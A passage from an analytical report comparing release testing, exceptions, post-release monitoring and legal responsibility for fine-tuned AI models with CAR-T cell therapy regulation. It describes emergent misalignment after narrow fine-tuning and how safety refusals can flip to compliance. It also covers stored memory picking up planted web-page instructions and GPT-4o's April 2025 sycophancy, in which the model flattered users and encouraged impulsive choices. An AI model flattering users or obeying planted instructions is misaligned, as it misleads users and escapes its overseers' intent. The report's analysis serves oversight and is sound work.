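A smaller change is not always safer, although all these methods partly assume that it is. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on data that can cause emergent misalignment, using adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64. Misbehaviour outside the training task was most common with the smallest adapter and close to zero with the largest. Among coherent answers in ordinary prose, the misaligned share fell from 15.8 per cent at rank 1 to 3.1 per cent at rank 64.

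A rank-1 adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 8,192 parameters, about 0.05 per cent as many as the layer itself. An adapter this small may have too few parameters to learn a behaviour limited to one situation, and may learn a general tendency instead.

The result shows that a limit on rank cannot replace a test of behaviour. It does not show that small adapters are usually worse, because it comes from one random seed, and versions of the model with 14 and 7 billion parameters showed little misbehaviour at any rank. The larger adapters also fitted the training data better, so rank was not the only difference.

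Measuring how far the weights or internal activity have moved is not a reliable guide either. Han and Takahashi compared the direction associated with refusals in each fine-tuned model with that in the original. The two directions were almost identical for Sushi-Coder, a programming model, but its average score had fallen by 13.8 points.

One reason may be that safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer, as earlier work cited by Han and Takahashi suggests. A slight change in the probabilities of those words could then turn "I can't" into "Sure", and the model would continue the answer from that opening.

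Harmful adapters are also quick to make. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that training one narrowly misaligned adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single processor. An attacker could take advantage of this, but a provider can also easily make such adapters to test its repair method.

### Personalising without training

If a service personalises through memory or instructions, all users share one model, and the provider can test it as thoroughly as it likes. Any loss of accuracy compared with a private adapter for each user may be acceptable. In Sui and colleagues' comparison, retrieving one past record was less accurate than a private adapter for film tags but slightly more accurate for news.

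The individual part remains, but it has moved from the weights to the text that the model reads before it answers. This resembles in vivo CAR-T therapy, where the injection is standard but the result depends on the patient. A stored note such as "always give me the full technical details" could change the answer to a dangerous question. The model's memory might also contain an instruction from a web page that the user once asked it to summarise. Sui and colleagues warn that personalisation based on history can pick up biases or manipulation in the user's data.

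Kempermann and colleagues' experiment with personal facts suggests that memory can also make answers safer. A model whose memory includes a user's eating disorder is less likely to recommend a strict diet.

On balance, it is better to store the individual part as text than in the model's weights. Staff or a program can remove a suspicious line from a stored profile and see how the model's responses change. The provider can also test the shared model with 1,000 invented profiles and 300 prompts for each. This would cost about $300 at the earlier prices, or somewhat more because the profiles lengthen the prompts. But a profile can change with every conversation, so a test of today's version may not apply next week.

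Where mistakes would be serious, a provider could replace free text with a fixed menu. Eight settings with three options each, such as short, medium or long answers, again make 6,561 combinations. This time there are no intermediate settings, so the provider can test every version of the model a user could choose, though not on every question the user might ask.

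## Using a product that failed its release test

A patient whose CAR-T lot fails a release test may not have time to wait for another. Regulators in the United States and Europe therefore let doctors use an out-of-specification product in some circumstances. Whether an AI provider should ever release a model that failed its tests depends on how many of those circumstances also arise with AI models.

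### Who decides

In the United States, a failed lot of an approved CAR-T therapy counts as an investigational drug. A doctor can still obtain it through expanded access, a scheme for seriously ill patients who have no satisfactory treatment left. FDA's *Expanded Access to Investigational Drugs for Treatment Use Questions and Answers* (2026) describes how several parties share the decision. The physician must judge that the product is probably no riskier than the disease. FDA then decides whether the disease is serious enough, whether a comparable alternative exists and whether the possible benefit justifies the risk. FDA may disagree with the physician because it has confidential data that the physician cannot see. An ethics board reviews the treatment, and the patient must consent. The manufacturer can still refuse to supply the product, and FDA cannot force it to.

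In an emergency, FDA can give permission by telephone. Otherwise, a new application for a single patient takes effect after 30 days unless FDA agrees to an earlier start. Some manufacturers run a standing programme for failed lots so that each patient doesn't need a new application. Celgene's *Expanded Access Protocol (EAP)* covers ide-cel, a CAR-T treatment for multiple myeloma (a cancer of the bone marrow). The patient must be clinically stable, and the physician, after talking to the patient, must consider a second manufacturing attempt infeasible or inappropriate.

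In the European Union, the physician and the manufacturer decide whether to use a failed cell product. The European Commission's manufacturing guidelines allow it to avoid "an immediate significant hazard to the patient", taking into account the alternatives and what would happen without the cells. The physician must request the product, and the manufacturer must give the physician its evaluation of the risks. The European Medicines Agency expects the manufacturer to notify the supervising authority within 48 hours of supplying the product (*Questions and answers on the use of out-of-specification batches*, 2026). In Britain, an NHS England panel must approve the use (Wellbelove, *Study backs use of out-of-specification CAR T*, 2025).

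The patient must also know that the product is out of specification. EMA wants this explained in lay language and stresses that no document can transfer responsibility to the patient. For clinical trials in the Netherlands, the national research ethics committee, CCMO, goes further and says participants should learn before they join that they might receive a failed product, if possible with an estimate of how likely this is. If their product does fail, they have to consent to receiving that particular product. Telling participants early gives them time to think about the question before their own cells have failed.

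### How the patients fared

Three studies compared patients who received failed products with patients who received standard ones. *Risk factors for CAR T-cell manufacturing failure and patient outcomes*, the British study of 981 people with lymphoma, followed the 38 whose CAR T-cell manufacturing had failed. Thirteen received an out-of-specification product, 11 received a product that met specification after another attempt, and 14 received no CAR-T cells. *Out-of-specification tisagenlecleucel does not compromise safety or efficacy* (Rossoff, Baggott and colleagues, 2021) used records from 15 US children's hospitals that gave Kymriah to young people with leukaemia. *CARVYKTI*, Johnson & Johnson's information page for doctors about its myeloma treatment (cilta-cel), summarises a comparison at the Mayo Clinic.

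Two expanded access studies had no comparison group. *Idecabtagene vicleucel manufacturing and clinical value of out-of-specification products* (Sidana, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers ide-cel. CGTLive's *Real-World Liso-Cel Nonconforming Product Efficacy and Safety* covers liso-cel, a lymphoma treatment.

| Study | Disease | Failed products given | Result with failed product | Result with standard product |
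|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK panel | Lymphoma | 13 | 52.8% alive after a year | 68.4% of 29 patients |
| Rossoff and colleagues | Leukaemia | 24 | 83% in complete remission at day 28 | 85% of 161 patients |
| Johnson & Johnson | Myeloma | 22 | 66.7% with at least a very good partial response at three months | 77.5% of 51 patients |
| Sidana and colleagues | Myeloma | About 94 | 75.4% responded | No comparison |
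| CGTLive | Lymphoma | 96 | 73% responded | No comparison |

None of the differences in the table was statistically significant, but some results were worse with failed products. At the Mayo Clinic, lymphocyte counts recovered more slowly in patients given failed products, although the difference had disappeared by day 15. The cancer progressed within three months in two of the 22 patients with failed products and in none of the 51 others. If the type of product made no difference, both cases would fall among the 22 by chance about 9 per cent of the time. After a median of 1.4 years, the shares of patients whose cancer had progressed were nearly equal, at two of 22 and four of 51.

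Nerve-related side effects were also more common with failed products at the Mayo Clinic (18.2 per cent, against 5.9 per cent with standard products). However, *Safety and efficacy of ciltacabtagene autoleucel for relapsed/refractory multiple myeloma* reported a rate of 22 per cent among 595 patients who all received standard products, so the rate in the Mayo Clinic's standard group may have been unusually low.

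In the British data, severe cytokine release syndrome, a dangerous inflammatory reaction, was also more common with failed products. AJMC's *Overcoming CAR T Manufacturing Failure in LBCL* (2025) gives rates of 15.4 per cent with failed products and 6.9 per cent with standard ones, but each rate represents only two affected patients.

The ide-cel response rate is uncertain. The percentages imply that Sidana and colleagues counted side effects in 94 patients but responses in only 65. Some of the other 29 may not have been followed for long enough. If none of the 29 responded, the rate would be 52 per cent.

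Lots fail fairly often, especially in myeloma. *CAR-T cell manufacturing failures and out-of-specification products* (Worel, Mooyaart and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European transplant centres. According to VJHemOnc's *Investigating production failure and out-of-specification production of CAR T-cell therapeutics*, the survey went to 202 centres and found more failures with products aimed at BCMA, the target in myeloma, than with those aimed at CD19. Johnson & Johnson puts the out-of-specification rate for cilta-cel at 8.8 per cent between July 2024 and October 2025. Most of the lots that failed at the first attempt, 249 of 385, went out through expanded access without a second attempt, although the rules describe such use as exceptional.

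### What similar outcomes show

The studies are too small to show that failed products work as well as standard ones. In the British study, one-year survival was 15.6 percentage points lower with failed products, but a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a range from 48 points lower to 15 points higher. For complete remission in the American children, the range is from about 22 points lower to 10 points higher.

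In the American study, one-year survival was higher with products that failed the release test than with those that passed, at 85 per cent compared with 70 per cent. The failures themselves presumably did not help patients, so the gap probably reflects chance or differences between the two groups. Either could also hide real harm in another study of this size.

Still, the results support the conclusion that the viability limit for Kymriah may be too strict. In 17 of the 24 American cases, the product failed because fewer than 80 per cent of its cells were alive. The limit in many of the original trials was 70 per cent, and all 17 products met it. All 24 patients received a number of living cells within the approved range. Healio's *Out-of-spec CAR-T appears safe, effective for younger patients with ALL* reports that an earlier analysis found a complete response rate of 94 per cent with products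 below 80 per cent viability and 84 per cent with the others. Hiroto Inaba of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told Healio that the 80 per cent limit seemed a bit conservative.

These findings are very weak evidence about worse failures. Four of the 24 American cases counted as out of specification because of the collected cells (three collections were too small and one was too old). Only two products had failed the interferon-gamma test, and none had failed for contamination. In Britain, manufacturers produced 20 out-of-specification products after failed first attempts or repeats, and doctors gave 13 of them to patients. Twelve of the 13 patients received the required dose of living cells. The liso-cel programme had its own release limits, so a lot that missed the commercial limits by too much could fail those too.

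The reason for the failure matters, but the British team had too few patients to analyse it. Higher doses generally go with better outcomes, although some patients respond to low ones, according to *A distinct CAR-T cell phenotype mediates therapeutic response at limited doses*. Low viability or an altered mix of T cells can make a product less effective and more toxic, according to *Peripheral Blood CD4/CD8 Ratio Predicts Out‐of‐Specification Products in Lisocabtagene Maraleucel Manufacturing*.

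Some trials are designed so that they can't measure how well failed products work. *Efficacy of one-stage cartilage repair using allogeneic mesenchymal stromal cells* describes a trial that allows patients to receive failed products but leaves those patients out of the efficacy analysis, so its results will show only whether the products caused harm.

#### The comparison that matters to the patient

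A doctor with a failed lot has to compare it with the remaining options, which include a standard product only if another manufacturing attempt succeeds. In the British study, about half of these attempts succeeded. For cilta-cel, 42 of 108 second attempts (39 per cent) produced a lot within specification.

Suppose a standard product gives a patient a 68 per cent chance of surviving the year and a failed one gives 53 per cent, roughly as in the British study. Suppose also that the chance without CAR-T cells is 20 per cent, an invented figure. If a second attempt succeeds with probability q, and the patient gets nothing when it fails, the chance of survival after choosing to wait is

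68q + 20(1 − q)

At q = 0.5, this is 44 per cent, so the failed lot is the better choice. Waiting is better only if q is above 0.69. A frozen failed lot can serve as a reserve if the patient stays well enough to receive it, which makes waiting more attractive. But some patients deteriorate during the wait, which the calculation leaves out.

The 11 British patients who waited and then received a standard product had a one-year survival of 46.8 per cent, no better than patients given failed products, even though the group excludes everyone for whom further attempts to make a standard product failed. The investigators therefore recommend giving a suitable out-of-specification product where one exists. This recommendation is reasonable, but the groups are too small to establish that it is right.

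### The argument for an exception

The case for using a failed cell product does not require the release limit to be wrong. It rests on four premises:

1. Without the product, the recipient will probably suffer grave harm.
2. Nothing comparable is available in time, including a second attempt.
3. Someone competent has examined the defect and judged that the likely benefit outweighs the risk.
4. The recipient bears the risk and consents to it.

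All four conditions hold for many CAR-T patients, though the third is well supported only for products that narrowly failed the release test. Most of the conditions don't hold for a typical rejected AI model.

**Grave harm.** An insurer whose claims model is blocked can keep working as it did before. It loses some time and money, but nobody's life depends on the model.

If a fine-tuned model fails its release test, the customer can use the base model or any earlier customised version that passed instead. Retraining costs tens of dollars in the examples described earlier and can take less than an hour, whereas making a second CAR-T product takes weeks. If several retrained models also fail, the training data are probably at fault.

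A CAR-T manufacturer can tell the physician that cell viability was 74 per cent instead of the required 80. For a fine-tuned AI model, neither Microsoft's verdict nor OpenAI's list of failed categories is enough to distinguish a near miss from a serious failure. A provider could easily fix this by storing the scores and running further tests.

A CAR-T patient who consents to treatment bears nearly all the medical risk. If the insurer's model reveals confidential details or wrongly recommends rejecting a claim, it harms claimants who did not agree to its use. A model that helps its user plan a violent crime endangers people who do not know it exists. The user's consent cannot justify either risk. Each lot of cells also goes into only one patient, while a model can answer thousands of requests a day and anyone with the file can copy it.

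Cell therapy also usefully separates requesting a failed product from selling it. The physician who requests it has a duty to the patient and does not normally profit from the sale, while a company that asks to release its own failed model has a commercial interest in the decision.

### Appeals against a rejection

Many customers with a rejected model need an appeal rather than an exception, because their model is safe and the test result was wrong. The provider could retest the model with a larger set of new prompts and have a person read a sample of the flagged answers. That person would quickly see, for example, that a quiz model that replies "B" to everything had been wrongly marked as dangerous.

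In the earlier invented example, a provider rejected 5,750 of 100,000 models, and 4,950 of the rejected ones were safe. If all 5,750 customers appealed, a $30 test for each would cost about $172,500. Reading 50 answers per model at two minutes each would take about 9,600 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. A refundable fee could discourage hopeless appeals.

If the appeal correctly classifies 95 per cent of both safe and unsafe models, it would release about 4,700 more safe models and 40 more unsafe ones, bringing the number of unsafe models released to 240. Letting every customer retrain and resubmit twice would release 488 unsafe models. An appeal is therefore safer than repeated attempts at the same test, as long as each model gets only one appeal.

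### A communication aid that fails the check

The strongest case for an exception would be a model that someone badly needs and that works only when customised. For example, motor neurone disease, which gradually destroys muscle control, might leave a man with speech that strangers and ordinary speech software can no longer understand. A model fine-tuned on his old messages and recordings of his speech could turn a few slurred words into full sentences. But the provider's release check might block it because the model has learned to express whatever he says and hardly ever refuses a request.

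Without the aid, he cannot describe his pain to a doctor or talk properly with his family. That is a serious harm even if it does not shorten his life. The base model does not understand him, and a written profile does not help. Retraining produces the same failure because the data teach the model to express everything. He also cannot supply better recordings, since his speech has worsened, much as some patients can no longer supply enough healthy T cells.

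Whether the provider should release the model depends on what it got wrong:

- If the check flagged sentences such as "I want to die", the test does not suit the product. A person who has this thought must be able to tell a doctor.
- If the model writes detailed instructions for making a weapon when asked, the defect is real and could harm others. The provider could limit the model to short sentences, run it only on his device and give it no access to email or payments. With those limits tested, an exception seems justified.
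- If the model sometimes answers "yes" when he means "no", the provider should not release it for decisions about his treatment or money. He might still accept it for casual conversation, provided that the people around him know about the fault.

Consent is a problem in all three situations. If he agrees through the aid, nobody can be sure that the agreement is his own. He would have to confirm it another way, for example by spelling words on a letter board with his eyes.

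The European procedure for cells would suit this case fairly well. A speech therapist or doctor with no stake in the provider could request the model, and the provider could supply a written evaluation of the defect. The exception could cover one named user for three months while the provider looks for a training method that fixes the fault. The provider can end the exception by switching the model off, which is not possible with a CAR-T infusion. However, this would take away the user's means of speaking, so it should not happen without a replacement.

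If several users of communication aids needed the same exception, the provider should reconsider its test. EMA asks manufacturers to review their out-of-specification lots every six months, partly to check whether the limits are still appropriate. A separate specification for these aids would mainly test whether the sentences they produce match what the user meant, which a general harm check does not measure.

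## Follow-up, withdrawal and responsibility after release

Some harms appear only long after a product has passed its tests, and others are too rare for a single hospital to notice a pattern. Manufacturers of CAR-T cells therefore have to follow patients for years after the infusion. In 2023, regulators learned from accumulating reports that a few patients had developed a new T-cell cancer.

### Fifteen years of follow-up

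The label checks that stop a patient from receiving someone else's cells also help investigators after treatment. FDA requires manufacturers to document the cells' path from collection to infusion. If a patient falls ill years later, investigators can use those records to trace the lot, its test results and the vector used to make it.

When a vector has inserted a gene into the cells' DNA, FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up. The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Regulation of Regenerative Medicines* describes this as at least five years of annual examinations, then ten years of annual interviews or questionnaires. FDA also wants a funded plan for continuing the follow-up if the company closes. The first patients to receive Kymriah commercially, in 2017, will complete their 15 years in 2032.

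Much of the data comes from two registries, one run by the Center for International Blood and Marrow Transplant Research and the other by its European counterpart. A registry collects the same information about every enrolled patient. FDA's *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (2025) explains that insurance claims and hospital records are less suitable because they were not designed for safety research and stop covering patients who change insurer or doctor. Registry data can also be biased, for example if sicker patients are more likely to enrol. FDA suggests using local doctors and video appointments so that fewer patients drop out. The FDA document was still a draft in March 2026.

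### The T-cell cancers

FDA announced in November 2023 that it was investigating T-cell cancers after CAR-T treatment, with about 20 cases reported. In January 2024 it began adding the risk to the boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a US drug label. FDA applied the warning to all approved CAR-T products, which target either CD19 or BCMA, and called for lifelong monitoring of patients.

The European Medicines Agency then reviewed every case reported worldwide up to April 11, 2024. *Secondary malignancy of T-cell origin after CAR T-cell therapy* (Berg, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) describes 38 cases among about 42,500 treated patients, or roughly one in 1,100. Of the 35 cases with a known date of onset, 22 appeared within a year of treatment.

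Other sources give very different percentages because they count different things. *Current landscape of vector safety and genotoxicity* cites 536 later cancers of all kinds in 12,394 reports of side effects, or 4.3 per cent. This percentage does not measure a patient's risk of cancer, since people who stay well generate no reports. *Mechanisms and management of CAR T toxicity* reports that 485 of 8,060 patients in follow-up studies (6 per cent) had a later cancer. Most of these were skin cancers or diseases of the blood-forming cells, and earlier chemotherapy can cause the latter.

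The number of reports also depends on how many doctors know what to look for. The European count rose from 25 to 38 in just over three months after the FDA's announcement, probably partly because of the publicity. Other cases may never have reached a regulator.

### The dispute over cause

A T-cell cancer after CAR-T treatment is not necessarily a result of it. Berg, Ruppert-Seipp and colleagues (2025), in *CAR T-cell-associated secondary malignancies challenge current pharmacovigilance concepts*, distinguish four possibilities:

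- The cancer arose from a T cell that never received the CAR gene.
- The vector entered a T cell that was already cancerous.
- The inserted gene disturbed the cell's own genes and helped to make it cancerous.
- A modified cell became cancerous for some other reason, and the CAR gene played no part.

Testing a tumour for the CAR gene narrows down the possible causes, but laboratories had done this in only 19 of the 38 cases. Seven of those tumours consisted of cells with the gene, and seven had no trace of it. The other five contained only a little, perhaps from ordinary CAR-T cells that had entered the tumour. The European reviewers judged the treatment a probable cause in seven of the 38 cases, a possible cause in 13 and an unlikely cause in 12, and left six unresolved.

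Finding the CAR gene in a tumour does not settle whether the therapy caused the cancer. One German patient developed a T-cell lymphoma six weeks after treatment, and the tumour had the CAR gene inserted in three places. None of the three affected genes was an established cancer gene, although researchers had recently proposed one of them as a driver of T-cell cancers. Nobody had tested whether the insertions changed the activity of these or neighbouring genes. *Precision Reprogramming in CAR-T Cell Therapy* describes evidence against the insertion as the cause in other patients. Three of 22 cases reported by FDA had the CAR gene in the cancer cells, but sequencing found cancer-related mutations that were older than the CAR-T product.

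The manufacturers maintained that they had no evidence that their products caused these cancers, according to Pink Sheet's *CAR-Ts Getting Boxed Warning On Secondary Malignancies Despite Sponsor Causation Questions*. The number of cases does not prove them wrong. Patients with B-cell cancers already have a raised risk of T-cell cancer, and two studies of patients who had not received CAR-T put that risk at up to 0.15 per cent over time. The reported rate after CAR-T is about 0.09 per cent, but the two figures are hard to compare because many CAR-T patients have been followed only briefly and doctors do not report every case.

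The tumours with the CAR gene are much better evidence, because they show that some of the infused cells, or their descendants, became part of a cancer. That seems enough to justify a warning even if the mechanism is unknown. EMA concluded that there was "at least a reasonable possibility" of a causal link, but that the treatment's benefits still outweighed the risk.

No release test could have prevented the German case. The product averaged 0.45 copies of the gene per cell, far below the limit of five used in Hong Kong, whereas the tumour averaged 2.36. Berg, Ruppert-Seipp and colleagues estimate that CAR-T patients worldwide have received more than 10 trillion random insertions. If a single harmful insertion caused each of the seven probable cases, fewer than one insertion in a trillion led to a case.

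### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have since relaxed some rules and tightened others. In June 2025, FDA ended a safety programme for CAR-T products that had required hospitals to be certified and to keep tocilizumab, a drug that treats cytokine release syndrome, immediately available. FDA (2025) reasoned that doctors now had enough experience with the early side effects. Manufacturers must still report side effects and run the 15-year studies.

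In December 2025, FDA leaders raised the possibility of shortening those studies, according to AABB's *FDA Leaders Outline New Regulatory Framework for Oncologic CAR T-Cell Therapy Approvals* (2025). Most of the known cases began early, but this is a weak argument for a shorter period because few patients have been followed long enough for a late cancer to appear.

In October 2025, the FDA added a boxed warning about severe bowel inflammation to the label of cilta-cel. AABB's *FDA Updates Labeling for J&J’s CAR-T Cell Therapy Following Reports of Enterocolitis* (2025) attributes the change to reports from both trials and ordinary use.

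In Europe, EMA now requires manufacturers to have a procedure for collecting and testing leftover tumour samples. Hospitals otherwise have little reason to order the test, since the result rarely changes the patient's treatment. *Secondary cancer after CAR-T cell therapy* (Bassinet-Kiladjian, Grandvuillemin and colleagues, November 2026), a French analysis of 20 later cancers in 19 patients, shows why testing matters. Most patients had other risk factors, which made the cause difficult to assess. The exception was a T-cell lymphoma of the skin, where doctors had found CAR-T cells in the blood and skin.

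### Why reports have to be pooled

Suppose one unit in 10,000 has a serious defect. A hospital or company with 100 units has a 99 per cent chance of never seeing it. Among 100,000 units there should be about ten cases, and the chance of having none is less than 1 in 20,000. But if people report only a tenth of the cases, the expected number of reports falls to one, and there is a 37 per cent chance that there will be none.

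Small datasets can also mislead. Berg, Bakker and colleagues cite a study that found one T-cell cancer among 449 patients and another that found none among 355. One case in 449 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 18,000.

A large number of reports is still not enough to reveal the defect if the same problem has other causes. Suppose that one unit in 1,000 produces a similar complaint for unrelated reasons. Among 100,000 units, the defect raises the expected number of complaints from 100 to 110. The total typically varies by about ten through chance alone, so nobody would notice the increase.

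Now suppose that every report names the version of the unit's shared component, that there are 100 versions with 1,000 units each, and that all ten defective units have the same version. That version would have about 11 complaints when one would be normal, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. The CAR gene similarly marked which tumours contained modified cells. Providers of customised models have to create such a marker themselves by recording which versions produced each answer.

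### Monitoring customised models

A useful log for a customised model would record the versions of the adapter and base model, the training recipe, settings such as temperature, and any warning from a safety filter. These take up little space and reveal little about the user. But incident investigators usually need the conversation itself, which may contain medical details or a client's secrets.

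A hospital could store the conversations on its own machines and send the provider only counts of each type of incident for each version. If a pattern emerged, the hospital could release the relevant conversations with the names removed. Very small groups would need more protection, because a report of one self-harm incident at a firm with three users could identify the person. If a customer runs downloaded weights, the original developer receives no logs and depends on the customer to report problems.

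Reports should also be pooled between providers. Several companies offer fine-tuning of Qwen models, so a fault in one Qwen base model could affect customers at all of these companies. Each provider might see two or three odd incidents and blame the customers' data. Drug regulators avoid this problem by collecting reports from all manufacturers in one database. There is no database as comprehensive for customised models, and a company that finds a fault in its own model often has no duty to publish it.

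#### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A fault in a shared model can reach a great many people within days. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published a week later, OpenAI explained how the update had passed its checks. The company had made several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial, but together they probably weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy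 and released the update because of the good evaluations and user response, a decision it later called wrong.

More test prompts of the same kind would not have helped, because the tests did not measure the fault. Complaints might not have revealed it quickly either, because a user whose bad idea has been praised may give the answer a thumbs-up, whereas a patient with a tumour usually sees a doctor. Monitoring therefore has to include both user reports and regular checks for known faults, such as asking the model for feedback on a deliberately poor business plan.

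ChatGPT's GPT-4o was a general model, so its update shows only how a shared fault can spread. A customised model tied to a fixed version of its base model would not have changed with that update. But any fault already in the fixed version would remain until someone repaired or retrained the model.

#### Releasing in stages

FDA recommends leaving time between patients in the first trials of a new CAR-T product, so that investigators can hold off treating the next patient if one has a serious reaction. Investigators also set stopping rules in advance. FDA's examples of events that trigger these rules include any death within 30 days of the infusion.

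A provider that retrains 100,000 personal models could similarly release 1,000 first and wait a day. If a fault affected one model in 100, about ten of the first users would have it. The provider would probably miss a fault that affected one model in 10,000, since there is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first 1,000 would have it. The provider should decide beforehand which results will stop the release. Testers gave OpenAI early warnings about the GPT-4o update, but the company had to weigh them against favourable scores when it was ready to launch.

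### Switching off a model, and why cells are different

OpenAI was able to withdraw the faulty update. On April 27, it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A provider can switch a single adapter back faster if it has kept the old one.

Doctors usually can't remove CAR-T cells after an infusion, and the cells can multiply and persist for years. Doctors can treat some of the effects, for example with tocilizumab, and some experimental products contain a gene that lets a drug kill the modified cells. FDA's cancer warning could inform decisions about future patients and lead to closer monitoring of earlier ones, but it could not undo their exposure.

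| | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Infused CAR-T cells | Usually not | Living cells and their effects |
| Model hosted by a provider | Yes, often within minutes or hours | Decisions people made on its advice, and any text it disclosed |
| Downloaded weights | No, the supplier can only warn users and offer a replacement | Every copy that people choose to keep |

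Withdrawing a fine-tuned model also requires a replacement. A customer whose only earlier version depends on GPT-4o will be unable to return to it once OpenAI retires that base model. Customers who rely on a model for urgent work should therefore keep a tested alternative, even if it is less accurate.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can make them delete a bad version. This is a reason to test open-weight models more thoroughly before release than models that the provider can switch off. An adapter that a company shares publicly needs the same caution, despite its small size.

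### Who is responsible under the EU AI Act

A CAR-T product has one licensed manufacturer, which remains responsible for safety monitoring after approval. Responsibility for a customised model may be divided between the developer of the base model, the company that fine-tuned it and the organisation that uses it.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for systems built with them. The developer of a general-purpose model must document how it was made, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious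 incidents.

A company that modifies a general-purpose AI model can itself become a provider of such a model. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of more than one third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modification uses more than that, the company counts as a provider. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the additional training data. The guidelines do not bind courts.

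Hardly any fine-tuning reaches this threshold. The computing needed to train a language model is approximately

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If a company trains all the weights of an existing model, N is the same before and after, so the ratio depends only on the tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 12 trillion to reach one third. The 200 billion tokens that Thomson Reuters used for continued training would be about 0.6 per cent of the original amount if its base model had been a Qwen3.

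If the modifier does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at one third of a fixed amount. The fixed amount is 10²³ operations for models without systemic risk and 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk. For a model with 70 billion parameters and no systemic risk, a modifier would reach the limit after about 80 billion tokens, so 200 billion would be well over it. A modifier's responsibilities can therefore depend on how much the original developer disclosed.

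#### Responsibility for the use

A company below the threshold can still have duties because of how it uses the model. Someone who turns a general-purpose system into one for a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of that high-risk system, however little computing this takes. An insurer that adapted a model to set prices for individual health insurance would fall under these rules, but one that adapted a model only to summarise motor claims for staff probably would not.

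Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use the systems must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. The original Act scheduled these duties for August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as health insurance. The Act also allows for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

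The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for injured people and treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can be liable as if it had made the product. Where safety rules set no threshold for substantial modification, an unforeseen change counts as substantial if it creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

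### Is compute a sensible measure of risk?

The amount of computing used in training has practical advantages as a legal threshold. A company can estimate it beforehand, and an authority can check it without agreeing on a definition of harm. Very large training runs are also more likely to add new abilities. The threshold spares thousands of small firms from documenting minor changes, which is reasonable when the original developer has already documented nearly all of the training.

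The one-third threshold is a poor guide to whether a modification has made a model less safe. Wang, Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B much less safe by fine-tuning it on only 5,000 harmless examples. At 200 tokens per example and ten passes over the data, this would be 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold.

A relative threshold also treats the same amount of additional training differently depending on how much training the model had originally. Training on 1 trillion new tokens would exceed one third of the original computing for a model first trained on 2 trillion tokens, but not for a model of the same size first trained on 36 trillion. The second model might still change more in ways that matter to users.

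For safety, it would make more sense to compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification, as FDA does when a manufacturer changes a process for making cells. The regulator could require anyone who offers a modified model to the public to run a standard set of tests on both versions and publish the difference in results. At the prices used earlier, 30,000 prompts for each version would cost about $60. The tests would miss some faults, as OpenAI's did, but they would have a good chance of detecting a large loss of safety that the compute threshold does not measure. The Commission could still use that threshold to decide who must document the training.
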